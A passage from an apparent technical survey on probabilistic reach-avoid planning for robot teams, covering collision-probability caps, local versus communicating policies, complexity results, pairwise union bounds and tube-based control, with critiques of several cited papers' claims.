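Everything above treats a collision and a missed deadline as equally bad. A cap on the collision probability changes which policies suffice. With a deadline, the fix is fairly mild. Give collision states the value $-\lambda$ instead of 0, with $\lambda$ as the price of a collision, and run the same recursion. Raising $\lambda$ makes the policy more careful. In the passage example with a deadline of four, three policies come out as $\lambda$ grows (breaking ties in favour of safety):

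| What the follower does while the leader is in the cell | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Enters with three or two steps left | 0.8595 | 0.0899 |
| Waits with three left, enters with two | 0.7873 | 0.0162 |
| Always waits | 0.6561 | 0 |

The first policy is best for $\lambda$ below 0.98, the last for $\lambda$ above 8.1, and the middle one in between. So a manager who considers a collision as bad as losing one successful delivery, on top of the failed run, should prefer the middle policy. If the collision probability is capped at 0.05, none of the three policies has a collision probability exactly at the cap. Randomly choosing a policy before the start, the first with probability 0.459 and the middle one otherwise, gives a collision probability of exactly 0.05 and a success probability of 0.820.

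Without a deadline, a policy that ignores time can do much worse than one that uses it. Omidi and colleagues proved that, for any number $\varepsilon$ below 1, there is a capped problem in which some policy that uses the time has a probability of reaching the target at least $\varepsilon$ higher than that of every stationary policy that respects the cap. Their proof again uses the three-state system, where $\beta$ is the probability that a system that keeps trying ends unsafe. They set $\beta=1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and the cap at $\beta(1-\beta)$.

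For $\varepsilon=0.95$, this makes $\beta$ about 0.0253 and the cap about 0.0247. Any stationary policy that ever tries exceeds the cap, though by less than 0.001, so the only permitted stationary policy never reaches the target. The policy that tosses a coin once at the start now tries forever with probability 0.975, and it reaches the target with probability 0.95.

The coin isn't essential. With $\beta=0.2$ and a cap of 0.16, the system can try exactly 15 times and then stop. It ends unsafe with probability $0.2\,(1-0.9^{15})=0.159$ and reaches the target with probability 0.635, nearly the 0.64 that the coin achieves. A stationary policy can't do this because it can't count. Alternatively, a policy can match the coin's 0.64 without any memory of the toss, by trying at step $t$ with a probability that falls over time:

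$$\frac{0.8\cdot 0.9^{t}}{0.8\cdot 0.9^{t}+0.2}.$$

This is the probability that a system's coin flip came up "try", given that the system is still in the neutral state at step $t$. It starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.33 by step 20.

For general finite models, Omidi and colleagues compute the best policy with a linear program whose variables are the long-run fractions of time that the system spends in each state with each action. The system stays in the target or the unsafe set once it enters, so the long-run fraction of time in the target equals the probability of reaching it, and the cap becomes one linear inequality. A second set of variables describes how the system moves before it reaches these final states. The solution gives two stationary policies, one for reaching the final states and one for the long run, and a rule for switching once, at random, from the first to the second. The controller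 needs one bit of memory to record whether it has switched.

A more realistic test gave much smaller gains than the worst case. A ship crosses a windy river towards a port, past an island, and may anchor permanently in a patch of shallow water. When the safety requirement is too loose to affect its route, the ship reaches the port with probability 0.669 and otherwise hits the island or a bank. When it must stay safe with probability 0.95, it anchors in 87% of runs and reaches the port in only 8%. Across the 12 reported safety levels, the switching policy improved on the stationary policy built from the same linear program by at most 16%, from 0.138 to 0.160, and at three levels it gave no improvement. The comparison does not rule out a better stationary policy. The guarantees also hold only for the gridded model, whose transition probabilities came from 100 random samples for each state and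 action.

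## When each robot sees only its own position

The joint recursion gives a success probability of 0.989 for the passage with a deadline of six, assuming that each robot always knows where the other is. A robot that misses one message cannot look up its next action. Local feedback policies avoid this problem because each robot acts only on its own state and the clock, but this restriction can lower the success probability and makes good policies harder to find.

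### What a local policy can express

For two robots with three actions each, a global policy at a given joint state is a $3\times 3$ matrix $W$ whose entries are the probabilities of the nine action pairs. If the robots act locally, with action probabilities $u$ and $v$, the matrix is the product $W=uv^{\top}$, which has rank one. Casselman and colleagues describe local policies as rank-one factorisations of global ones. For three robots on 40 cells and a deadline of 15 steps, the local method stores 1,920 numbers, while the global one stores about a million.

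The rank-one restriction alone does not lower the best achievable probability. Some deterministic global policy is always optimal, and its matrix has rank one because it puts all its probability on one action pair. The loss comes from the further requirement that $u$ not change with the other robot's position.

The restriction also changes the shape of the problem. Suppose two robots face one doorway and exactly one of them must go. If they go with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the team succeeds with probability

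$$F(x,y)=x(1-y)+(1-x)y.$$

The plans $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both succeed with probability 1, but their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, succeeds with probability 0.5. The maximisation problem is therefore not concave, because in a concave problem the average of two optimal plans is also optimal. The slope at $(0.5, 0.5)$ is also zero in both directions, so a gradient method that starts there stays there.

Casselman and colleagues prove more generally that the success probability is multilinear, meaning it is linear in each robot's transition probabilities at each step when the rest are held fixed. Some deterministic local policy is therefore always optimal among local policies, so the robots don't need to randomize.

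### The passage without messages

The best local policies for the passage example can be worked out by hand. A robot in the shared cell should always try to leave, so the only choice is the steps at which a robot still at its start tries to enter.

| Deadline | Best global policy | Best local policies | A tries to enter at steps | B tries to enter at steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8595 | 0.8595 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 |
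| 5 | 0.9527 | 0.9527 | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 6 | 0.9889 | 0.9781 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |

With deadlines of four and five, the lack of communication does not lower the probability of success, because B's best action at each step is the same wherever A may be. With a deadline of five, for example, A cannot be done by step 2, and B should wait whether A is in the cell or still outside. At step 3, with three steps left, B should enter whether A is done or still in the cell. If A has failed twice and is still at its start, the robots swap roles. A knows its own position and knows from the clock that B is about to enter, so A waits and enters one step after B.

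With a deadline of six, this pattern fails at step 3, when four steps are left. By then A is done with probability 0.81, in the cell with probability 0.18, and still outside with probability 0.01. B should enter if A is done (0.996 against 0.972 for waiting) and wait if A is in the cell (0.963 against 0.905 for entering). Because B can't tell these two cases apart, it does better to always enter at step 3, which lowers the success probability by 0.011, than to always wait, which lowers it by 0.020.

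One message from A to B after the second step would recover the whole difference. Constant communication is much more than this team needs.

### Improving one robot at a time

For larger teams, which need an algorithm, Casselman and colleagues give every robot the same objective, the team's success probability $F$. The robots take turns changing their policies to improve $F$ given the others' current policies, until no robot can improve $F$ by changing only its own policy. The resulting policies form a Nash equilibrium. This is a potential game, meaning that one function rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. Here that function is $F$, because all the robots have the same payoff.

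Each robot $i$ updates in three stages. The algorithm first pushes every other robot's start distribution forward through its policy, which gives the probability $\rho^t(s_{-i})$ that the others are in positions $s_{-i}$ at step $t$. It then computes the joint value function $V^t$ of the policies backward from the deadline. Finally it averages over the others' positions and picks the best action for each of robot $i$'s own states:

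$$W_i^t(s_i)=\max_{a}\sum_{\hat s_i}P_i(\hat s_i\mid s_i,a)\sum_{s_{-i},\,\hat s_{-i}}\rho^t(s_{-i})\,y^t(s_{-i},\hat s_{-i})\,Y(s)\,V^{t+1}(\hat s).$$

Here $y^t$ is the probability that the other robots move from $s_{-i}$ to $\hat s_{-i}$ under their policies, and $Y(s)$ is 0 if any two robots share a cell and 1 otherwise.

In the passage example with a deadline of six, this works well. If both robots' initial policy is to try to enter at every step, they usually collide, and the team succeeds with probability 0.165. B's best reply is to hold back until step 3, which raises the probability to 0.972. A's best reply to that is to stop trying to enter at step 3, which raises it to 0.978, the highest probability that local policies can achieve.

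### What the convergence argument covers

The weights $\rho^t(s_{-i})$ are plain occupancy probabilities, so they include runs in which robot $i$ has already hit another robot and its current action no longer matters. The factor $Y(s)$ removes collisions at the current step but not earlier ones. In the passage this is harmless, because a robot only has a choice to make while it is still at its start, before it can have hit another robot.

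It can matter elsewhere. Suppose noise sends A north or south with probability 0.5 each, and B must cross the first cell of the northern route just when A would be there if it went north. If B crosses without a collision, A must have gone south. Two steps later, B chooses between a northern exit and a slightly better southern one, and A will be at whichever exit lies on A's route. Under the plain weights, A is still in the north with probability 0.5, so the two exits look equally dangerous and B takes the southern one, where it collides in every run without an earlier collision.

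So an update can lower the team's success probability, although the potential-game argument assumes that every update raises it. A repair would take little extra computation, because the algorithm already tabulates the joint value function. The algorithm can run the joint distribution forward under the current policies, delete every run that collides, and use the remaining probabilities as the weights. If it then updates robot $i$'s actions backward from the deadline, no change can lower $F$. The stopping point is weaker, however, because no change at a single step helps there but a change at several steps still might.

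Casselman and colleagues overstate what even exact best replies guarantee. Their theorem is that the method reaches an equilibrium in polynomial time, and they support it only by citing Monderer and Shapley's original paper on potential games. The standard argument shows that the process must stop, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and $F$ rises with every change, so no policy set comes up twice. But counting policies gives no useful limit on the number of rounds, since one robot with 40 cells, four actions and 15 steps has $4^{600}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{361}$. Each round also takes time exponential in the number of robots, because the update sums over joint states.

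The equilibrium can also be poor. If both robots in the passage wait forever, they are in a Nash equilibrium with success probability 0, because neither can raise it alone if the other never arrives. In a less extreme example with two aisles, suppose the team succeeds with probability 0.95 if A goes left and B goes right, 0.80 if they swap aisles, and 0.3 if they share one. A team that starts with the second arrangement stays at 0.80, because reaching 0.95 requires both robots to switch at once. The best local policies do form an equilibrium, but the process may stop at a different one.

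The exact success probability of any set of local policies is still a sound lower bound on the best success probability that a global policy can achieve.

### The grid tests

Casselman and colleagues tested the method on grids where the robots must cross between the left and right edges and their paths conflict. As before, $p$ is the probability that a move succeeds.

| Test | Cells | Deadline | Robots | $p$ | Trials |
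|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress over rounds | 40 | 15 | 3 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 50 |
| Gap to the global optimum | 36 | 12 | 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 100 |
| Growing grid | 4 to 64 | 15 | 2 | 0.95 | 100 |
| Growing team | 9 | 5 | 2 to 8 | 0.95 | 100 |

Each robot started by taking its own shortest path, which led to collisions in around 30% of runs. Over the next 5 to 10 iterations, the robots learned to go around one another and the results stabilized. Noisier motion caused more collisions that no policy could avoid.

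With two robots, the success probability stayed close to the global optimum over the whole range of $p$, although the collision probability and the arrival probability each differed more from the optimum's when $p$ was 0.8 or lower. Results also varied more from trial to trial than the global policy's did. The tests covered only pairs, so they don't measure how far eight robots that don't share their positions would fall short of eight that do.

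On a $6\times 6$ grid, the local method used about a hundredth as much memory as the exact method, and it stayed below 4 MB on every grid size. In the growing-team test, updating each of the eight robots once took up to 45 minutes. The exact method did not finish within 10,000 seconds for any team of four or more.

That last comparison overstates the local method's advantage. On nine cells, four robots with four commands and at most four outcomes per move need about 430 million multiplications per backward step, or about two billion for the whole deadline. A compiled program that skips impossible moves does this in seconds. The tests ran in Python, and the running times that Casselman and colleagues derive for both methods count all pairs of joint states, including the majority that no single move connects. The local method's actual advantage is a factor of $|A_i|^{N-1}$, since it tries one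 robot's actions at a time instead of all combinations. For eight robots with four actions each, this factor is 16,384, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of robots. Eight robots on nine cells also leave only one cell free, so this test measures the amount of computation and provides little evidence about success.

Casselman and colleagues suggest speeding up the computation further by ignoring the other robots' positions with probability below a small threshold. The resulting policy is still usable, but its success probability needs a separate exact evaluation before anyone treats it as a bound.

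### Other robots as random obstacles

An older approach avoids the joint state by treating another robot with a fixed policy as a randomly moving obstacle, of the kind that Summers and co-authors studied in *A stochastic reach-avoid problem with random obstacles* (2011). If $\rho^t(s)$ is the probability that the other robot occupies cell $s$ at step $t$, a planner can run the recursion over one robot's states and multiply by $1-\rho^t(s)$ at every step. This takes as much computation as planning for a single robot, plus one forward pass for each of the others.

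Multiplying the per-step probabilities of no collision is correct only if the obstacle's positions at successive steps are independent, and a robot's positions are not. The product can be too low or too high. Suppose A has broken down in a particular aisle cell with probability 0.1 and is otherwise nowhere near it, and B spends three steps in that cell. The true probability of no collision is 0.9, but the product is $0.9^3=0.729$. Now suppose A will pass through B's cell at exactly one of the next ten steps, each equally likely, and B stays there for all ten. A collision is certain, but the product is $0.9^{10}=0.349$. A planner that uses this shortcut therefore gets only an estimate, with no guaranteed bound in either direction.

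Keeping the obstacle's position in the state removes the error, but the state is then the joint state again. The single-robot recursion also omits whether the other robots arrive. B may be safest when it blocks A until the deadline, and A's failure to arrive does not lower B's own success probability.

### When messages fail or only some robots can talk

Radio links that sometimes drop out are the ordinary case between constant messages and none. Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Planning Not to Talk*, start from a joint policy that needs full communication and use "imaginary play" when the link fails. A robot that loses contact simulates its teammates, drawing their moves from the model and the joint policy, and acts as if the simulated positions were real. When the link returns, it replaces them with the true positions. Each robot therefore needs some memory, so its policy isn't strictly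 a local feedback policy.

In the passage with a six-step deadline, suppose the link never works and both robots simulate the best global policy, with A going first. B enters at step 3 whenever its simulated A is done, regardless of where the real A is. The team succeeds with probability 0.970, compared with 0.978 for policies designed for no communication.

Without any communication, each robot's path has the same distribution as before, but the paths are now independent. The damage therefore depends on how strongly the joint policy ties the paths together. Karabag and colleagues measure this by the total correlation $C$, the sum of the entropies of the individual paths minus the entropy of the joint path. If $v^{\text{full}}$ is the reach-avoid probability with full communication, imaginary play achieves at least

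$$v^{\text{full}}-\sqrt{1-e^{-C}}.$$

The bound holds no matter when the link fails, even if failures depend on where the robots are, as they would behind a hill, but it is loose. Suppose two robots always succeed by sharing one fair coin toss to decide who goes first. Then $C=\ln 2\approx 0.693$, and the bound guarantees a success probability of only 0.293 without the link. If the robots tossed separate coins, they would succeed half the time. To certify that losing the link lowers the success probability by at most 0.05, $C$ has to be about 0.0025 or less, so the bound is informative only for robots that hardly depend on one another.

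If each step's communication fails independently with probability $q$, then $qC$ replaces $C$. A different bound is better when failures are rare:

$$v^{\text{full}}(1-q)^{\,\ell/v^{\text{full}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the average length of a run. With $v^{\text{full}}=0.99$, runs of 12 steps and a failure rate of 1%, it guarantees 0.876.

Karabag and colleagues then search for joint policies with a high success probability and a low total correlation. In their test, two robots can reach their targets through a short shared valley or a longer one beside a lake, and each move slips with probability 0.05. The policy that assumes perfect communication sends both robots through the short valley, taking turns. It succeeds in 99% of simulated runs with communication and 82% without. The low-correlation policy sends them through different valleys and succeeds in 97% either way. The abstract gives its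 total correlation as a fifth of the other policy's, but the results section reports a difference of three orders of magnitude, so I would not rely on either figure. The search uses the full joint state space and finds only a local optimum.

In *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions*, Soudijani and Dimitrova (2025) plan for three robots. At each step, only two of them can exchange exact positions. All three always know roughly where the others are, such as which row of the grid they are in, and a communication policy uses this public information to choose which pair talks. The third robot uses imaginary play. A quantity $D$ measures how much coordination the action policy needs beyond what the chosen pairs supply, and the loss in success probability is at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$.

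Counting only the coordination that the pairs can't supply can favor a different policy than minimizing total correlation does. In one of the four test scenarios, the policy with the lowest total correlation (0.591) needs all three robots to coordinate at the second step, which the rules forbid. A policy with a total correlation of 0.693 never needs more than two robots to coordinate at a time, and it succeeds with probability 1.

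The hardest scenario is a crowded $3\times 3$ grid where moves succeed with probability 0.9. With full communication the best probability is 0.958, and no pair of policies reaches it at zero cost. When Soudijani and Dimitrova lower the requirement to 0.92, their method finds a policy with zero cost. Zero cost here still includes two robots communicating at every step and all three sharing their rows. They state the 0.92 for unrestricted communication, but it also holds in the restricted case because the loss bound is 0 when $D=0$. The cost must be almost exactly zero, however, since a cost of 0.0001 already allows a loss of 0.01. Running times ranged from a few minutes to three hours on grids of at most 12 cells.

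A less reassuring result comes from a neighbouring field, in which designers give each agent its own payoff and let the team reach an equilibrium. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) prove in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* that when one agent loses contact with just one other, the outcome can become arbitrarily bad, however weakly the two affect each other and however the agent tries to compensate. They also find that the structure of the problem limits the harm and that richer sets of actions increase it.

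### How hard planning with partial information is

When the full state is visible, a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of joint states. If a single decision-maker sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If several robots each see only part of the state and cannot share what they see, the problem is NEXP-complete, among the hardest whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes this last increase in difficulty to the lack of a shared belief about the state, and notes that a channel that makes every observation public turns the problem back into one with a single decision-maker.

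*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves the NEXP result for problems with a deadline. The result holds for two or more agents in general, and for three or more if the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve these problems, even if P = NP.

The problem is easier when the robots' motion errors are independent and each robot sees its own position. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) studies classes with independent transitions and observations, whose complexity lies between P and NEXP. Karabag and colleagues report that finding the best local policies is NP-complete when there is a deadline and no communication. The problem is in NP because a set of local policies is a short table, and the joint recursion for a fixed policy checks its success probability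 in time polynomial in the number of joint states. That number grows exponentially with the size of the team, which adds to the difficulty for large fleets.

Goldman and Zilberstein also find that adding communication doesn't lower the worst-case complexity of any class they consider. This is consistent with the claim about public channels, because a free channel that is always on leaves no communication to plan, while having to choose when to talk gives robots an extra decision.

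Checking policies also gets harder when there is no deadline and a policy can depend on a robot's whole history of observations. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026) recall in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* that the question of what a coalition can achieve is then undecidable, even without randomness. They limit the agents to a fixed amount of memory and let every transition probability deviate by up to $\varepsilon$ from its nominal value. For deterministic coalition policies, the problem is then in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one step above NP. A solver guesses the coalition's policies and checks them against every reply by the other agents.

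## Bounds assembled from single robots and pairs of robots

Local policies need no messages, but verifying them exactly still requires the joint state space, which has about $10^{16}$ states for ten robots on 40 cells. A sound lower bound on their success probability takes far less computation. The team fails only if a robot fails by itself or two robots collide, and models of one or two robots are enough to compute the probabilities of those events.

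### From team failure to a sum

Let $M_i$ be the event that robot $i$ misses its target or hits an obstacle, and let $C_{ij}$ be the event that robots $i$ and $j$ collide at some step up to the deadline. If robots that arrive stay done, a run in which none of these events happens is a success. The union bound then gives

$$\Pr[\text{team fails}]\;\le\;\sum_{i}\Pr[M_i]+\sum_{i<j}\Pr[C_{ij}].$$

This inequality holds however the events depend on one another. It is loose only because it counts a run with several failures more than once.

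Computing the terms from models of one or two robots requires assumptions about the robots' errors and policies. If the robots' motion errors are independent and each robot follows a local policy, a robot's path has the same distribution whatever the other robots do. A model of robot $i$ alone then gives $\Pr[M_i]$, and a model of robots $i$ and $j$ gives $\Pr[C_{ij}]$. If one gust pushes both robots, the pair's model must include the joint distribution of their errors, but it still doesn't have to include a third robot.

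Real robots that collide may stop or break, so their later paths depend on each other. The calculation avoids this dependence by letting robots pass through one another. The two models agree up to the first collision, so a run that succeeds in one also succeeds in the other.

In the passage example with a deadline of six, suppose A tries to advance at every step and B does so from step 3 onwards. The three terms are:

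| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A is not done after six tries | 0.000055 |
| B is not done after four tries | 0.003700 |
| Both are in the cell at some step | 0.024711 |
| Sum | 0.028466 |

Nearly all of the collision probability comes from step 3. By then A has had three tries and is in the cell with probability 0.027, and B enters with probability 0.9, so they collide at that step with probability 0.0243. Later encounters add 0.0004 to the total.

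The team therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.97153, and the joint recursion gives the exact value, 0.97159. Multiplying the three separate chances of avoiding failure gives 0.97163, which is above the exact value and so is not a lower bound. The product would be exact if lateness and collisions were independent, but a late B tends to avoid collisions. B enters the cell at step 3 in 90% of all runs but in only 24% of the runs in which it is late, and A has usually left by the time a delayed B enters.

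A second union bound, over time steps, makes the two-robot model unnecessary. The probability that two robots ever share a cell is at most the sum, over steps and cells, of the product of their occupancy probabilities. For the passage, this gives 0.02496 instead of 0.02471, and a team bound of 0.97128. A planner that treats other robots as random obstacles therefore gets a sound bound if it adds these probabilities instead of multiplying the chances of no collision. Pair terms can also come from a barrier function for each pair, as in *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026).

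### What more robots cost

If a team of ten robots may collide with probability at most 1%, splitting that limit equally among its 45 pairs allows each pair about 0.022%. Fifty robots make 1,225 pairs, which allows each about 0.0008%. The split need not be equal. Two robots whose routes never meet have a collision probability of zero, so their share can go to a pair whose routes must cross.

The computation stays small. With 40 cells per robot and four possible outcomes per move, each step takes about 25,600 multiplications for a pair with fixed policies and about 1.2 million for all 45 pairs.

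The bound is nearly exact in the passage because failures there are rare and seldom coincide. It can be much looser when one cause produces many collisions. Suppose a robot breaks down in a junction with probability 1%, and nine others must cross the junction without being able to see it. Each of the nine pairs has a collision probability of 1%, so the sum is 9%, although the team collides in only 1% of runs. Analysing the ten robots together would remove the multiple counting, but would again require modelling their joint state.

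### When a third robot matters

When robots react to each other, adding up collision probabilities from separate models of each pair can underestimate the team's collision probability. Suppose A and B drive in neighbouring lanes, and B swerves into A's lane whenever it sees C stopped ahead, which happens with probability 0.2. The model of A and B has no collisions because B has no reason to swerve without C. The model of B and C has none because B swerves in time, and the model of A and C has none because they never meet. The three pair probabilities therefore add up to zero, but when all three robots are present, A and B collide with probability 0.2.

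The union bound is still correct in this case, but the number for A and B is wrong because it describes how B behaves when C is absent. A model can give a sound number by including C or by letting C behave in the worst possible way, as in the earlier games against an opponent. The second option keeps the model small but may be very pessimistic. If C can always make B swerve, the worst-case collision probability for A and B is 1.

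### Learned drone policies, checked pair by pair

This difficulty arises in full with learned neural-network policies, because each drone may respond to every neighbour it hears from. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studies drones that must capture three fixed targets on a $20\times20$ grid within 200 steps. Each drone's network was trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. At every step, a drone sends one of 128 messages to drones within eight cells, then moves one cell or stays.

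A neural network is too complicated for a probabilistic model checker to take as input, so Farooq and Iqbal first approximate it by a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. They trained the trees on 100,000 examples of the networks' choices, with tests on designed features such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range. For five drones, each tree has about 1,800 tests and chose the same action as the network in 97.9% of new cases. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations agreed with the network in 78.2%.

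Each tree is next translated into the input language of PRISM, the model checker described earlier. Every test must become a condition on whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". Where the examples that reach a leaf disagree about the action, the model takes the tree's choice with a probability that matches their level of agreement, 0.94 on average, and otherwise picks another action at random.

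PRISM then computes a collision probability for each pair, and the union bound adds them up. Each pair model has about 160,000 reachable states. The results for three team sizes were:

| Drones | Pairs | Union bound on collisions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.10% from the joint model |
| 5 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.2% in simulations of the networks |
| 7 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.38% in simulations |

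The limit was 1%, so all three teams passed. Checking all the requirements took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven. Farooq and Iqbal note that the sum for ten drones could reach 1.35% even if each pair's probability were only 0.03%.

These numbers cover less than a reach-avoid probability would. The drones in the model always move exactly as commanded, so the randomness comes from their starting positions and the trees' errors, and the 0.3% does not account for wind. The model also misses collisions between drones that swap cells. The five-drone team did much worse on the reach half of the task, capturing all three targets in time with probability 43.8%, below the required 50%.

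The 0.3% is also an estimate, not a sound bound, mainly because of how the pair models treat the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal ran 1,000 simulations and recorded how drones moved in each of 48 contexts, defined by rough position, number of neighbours and distance to them. In the pair models, the remaining drones move at random with those frequencies. The median context had 87 samples, and four contexts had none. More data would reduce the sampling error, but each context would still average over situations in which a real drone behaves differently. In the lane example, such a model might have B swerve a fifth of the time whether or not C was there.

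Farooq and Iqbal do not claim a conservative bound, but their argument that the errors are harmless fails. They allow an error of 0.08 percentage points for each of 21 pairs and conclude that the total stays well below 1%. These errors add up to 1.68 points, which raises the total from 0.41% to about 2.1%. The 0.08 is also only how much the team's result changed when they halved the data, not a maximum error.

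Going from trees back to networks gives no useful guarantee. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the collision probability can rise by at most the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, this bound is 4.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

They propose replacing the estimated frequencies with confidence intervals, and expect this to raise the collision figure for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The intervals would account for the limited number of samples, with a stated confidence, but not for the coarse contexts or the difference between trees and networks.

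### Giving each robot its own share of the risk

The same sum can guide planning. If the team may fail with probability 0.2, a planner can give each of two robots a failure allowance of 0.1 and plan for them separately. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low et al., 2024) proves that the two policies together meet the team's requirement. If the robots move independently, the team succeeds with probability at least $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, which is only 0.01 above the union bound's guarantee of 0.8.

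The robots in their problem also share a reward that depends on both of their positions, which makes separate planning harder. Each robot assumes that the other will complete its own task with probability at least 0.9 but will otherwise act in the worst way for the shared reward. This is much milder than assuming a fully hostile partner. A linear program then finds the robot's best policy under this assumption, and the program's optimal value is a lower bound on the reward that the two policies earn together.

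On an $8\times8$ grid, the joint linear program had 10.2 million variables and took nine and a half hours. The separate programs had about 23,000 variables each and took 57 seconds in total, and the resulting policies achieved 98.6% of the best reward. Across all the grids and two kinds of task, planning separately was 51 to 686 times faster.

The guarantee doesn't cover collisions between the robots. Both start in the same cell, and sharing a cell only reduces the reward for that step from 2 to 1. A collision limit would depend on both robots, so neither robot's allowance could include it without a further pair term.

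*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues, 2018) presents an earlier method that has the same gap but also decides which robot does which tasks. It puts the robots' models in a sequence instead of multiplying them into a joint model. The planner works through the first robot's tasks and can then switch to the second robot, which takes the remaining tasks. A path's success probability is the product of the robots' separate success probabilities, so the best path gives the best allocation. For two robots with nine tasks on a map of 30 places, the sequence had 30,720 states and the joint model had 460,800. Planning took 4.4 seconds with the sequence and 54 minutes with the joint model, and both achieved the same success probability.

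The robots carry out this plan at the same time, so the second robot can't wait to see which tasks the first one finished. Faruq and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every action either has its intended result or permanently disables the robot. To handle failures, they build the joint model only for states that the chosen policies can reach, and reallocate the remaining tasks from each failure state, starting with the most likely. The planner can stop at any point and keep the cases it has covered. The assumption excludes robots that slip into neighbouring cells, and Faruq and colleagues leave collisions to future work.

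### Promises to stay in a region

Single-robot guarantees can rule out collisions if each robot is required to stay in a region that no other robot enters at the same time. In the passage example, suppose A must finish by step 3, and B must stay out until step 3 and finish by step 6. If both meet these requirements, they can't collide. A meets its requirement with probability 0.972 and B with probability 0.9963. Each probability depends only on that robot's own errors, so the two can be multiplied, and the team succeeds with probability at least 0.9684.

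The pair check gave 0.97153. The promise gives a smaller value because it counts every late A as a failure, even when B is also delayed and nothing goes wrong. However, its number of terms grows with the number of robots, not the number of pairs. For ten robots and a limit of 1%, each robot may break its promise with probability 0.1%, compared with 0.022% for each pair.

In *Symbolic Reach-Avoid Control of Multi-Agent Systems*, Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues build such regions automatically. A fast planner first computes one path for the whole team, ignoring disturbances but leaving enough margin that any motion within it still reaches the targets and avoids collisions. This margin forms a tube around each robot's planned path. A second program then computes a controller for each robot that keeps it inside its tube under any disturbance within fixed limits. The robots do not need to communicate.

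For ten drones, planning the paths took 78 seconds, and each drone's controller took under 40 seconds to synthesize. Synthesis on the joint model ran out of memory on a machine with 1.5 terabytes. The margin needs tuning, because a tube that is too wide may leave no room for a joint path, and one that is too narrow may be impossible to follow. The guarantee covers every disturbance within the limits, but it doesn't extend to larger ones or give a probability.

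Vlahakis, Lindemann and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Tube-based Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems under Signal Temporal Logic*, add the probability for robots with linear motion and independent random disturbances. They choose a region for each robot's disturbance that contains it with probability $\theta_i$ at every step. If no disturbance leaves its region, every robot stays in its tube. Over $T$ steps, this happens with probability at least

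$$1-T\Bigl(1-\prod_i\theta_i\Bigr),$$

which multiplies over independent robots and applies the union bound over time. They demonstrate the method on ten agents.

The regions can be very large if the planner knows only the variance of the disturbance. By Chebyshev's inequality, an ellipse with a radius of $\sqrt{2/(1-\theta)}$ standard deviations contains a two-dimensional disturbance with probability at least $\theta$. Vlahakis and colleagues print the general formula with $\theta$ where $1-\theta$ belongs, which makes the region too small. For ten robots to stay in their tubes for 20 steps with probability 0.9, $\theta$ must be about 0.9995, which requires a radius of 63 standard deviations. If the disturbance is known to be Gaussian, a radius of 3.9 is enough.

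Promises may also depend on each other. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent may assume that all the others keep their promises while it keeps its own. This circular reasoning is sound for promises of the form "never leave this region", provided that each robot can keep its promise for one more step as long as everyone has kept theirs so far. Under that condition, no robot is ever forced to be the first to break its promise.

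Robots can also commit to new constraints on their motion as they move. *Collaborative-Online-Learning-Enabled Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) uses a protocol that allocates space to robots, which prevents collisions between them as long as the planning problem at each step has a solution. Only the risk of collisions with obstacles then remains.

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes outdoor tests in which each of eight drones repeatedly computed a box meant to contain every position it could reach in the next four seconds. Each drone broadcast its box, and any drone whose box overlapped another's took avoiding action. One round took about half a second, most of which was spent on radio communication. The method checks pairs of drones during flight and does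 not give a probability of success beforehand.

### Limits on fractions of a large team

With hundreds of robots, the risk allowed for each pair may be too small to achieve, and a mission may not need every robot to arrive. The requirement can then limit the fraction of the team in each region. Kaza (2025), in *Distributional Reachability Analysis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, uses a swarm of 100 drones to argue that knowing the probability of each drone being in a given place isn't enough to check such a requirement. Suppose each drone is in a no-fly zone with probability 0.02. If the drones move independently, seven or more are there at once in fewer than one run in 200, but if one gust carries them all together, the whole swarm is there in one run in 50.

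Fu and Dubey (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, plan for $N$ identical robots with independent motion errors. Each robot chooses its action from its own state and how the team is currently spread out. At some chosen step $t^*$, the fraction of robots in the target region must be at least $\alpha_r$ with probability at least $1-\delta_r$. At every step up to then, the fraction in the unsafe region must be at most $\beta_u$ with probability at least $1-\delta_u$.

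The common shortcut for large teams, called a mean-field model, tracks only the average fraction in each state. Its size doesn't depend on $N$, but a plan that puts the average exactly at a limit breaks the limit about half the time. Fu and Dubey therefore also track the variance, which shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Cantelli's inequality turns a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ into a guarantee. The fraction in the target is at least $\alpha_r$ with the required probability if

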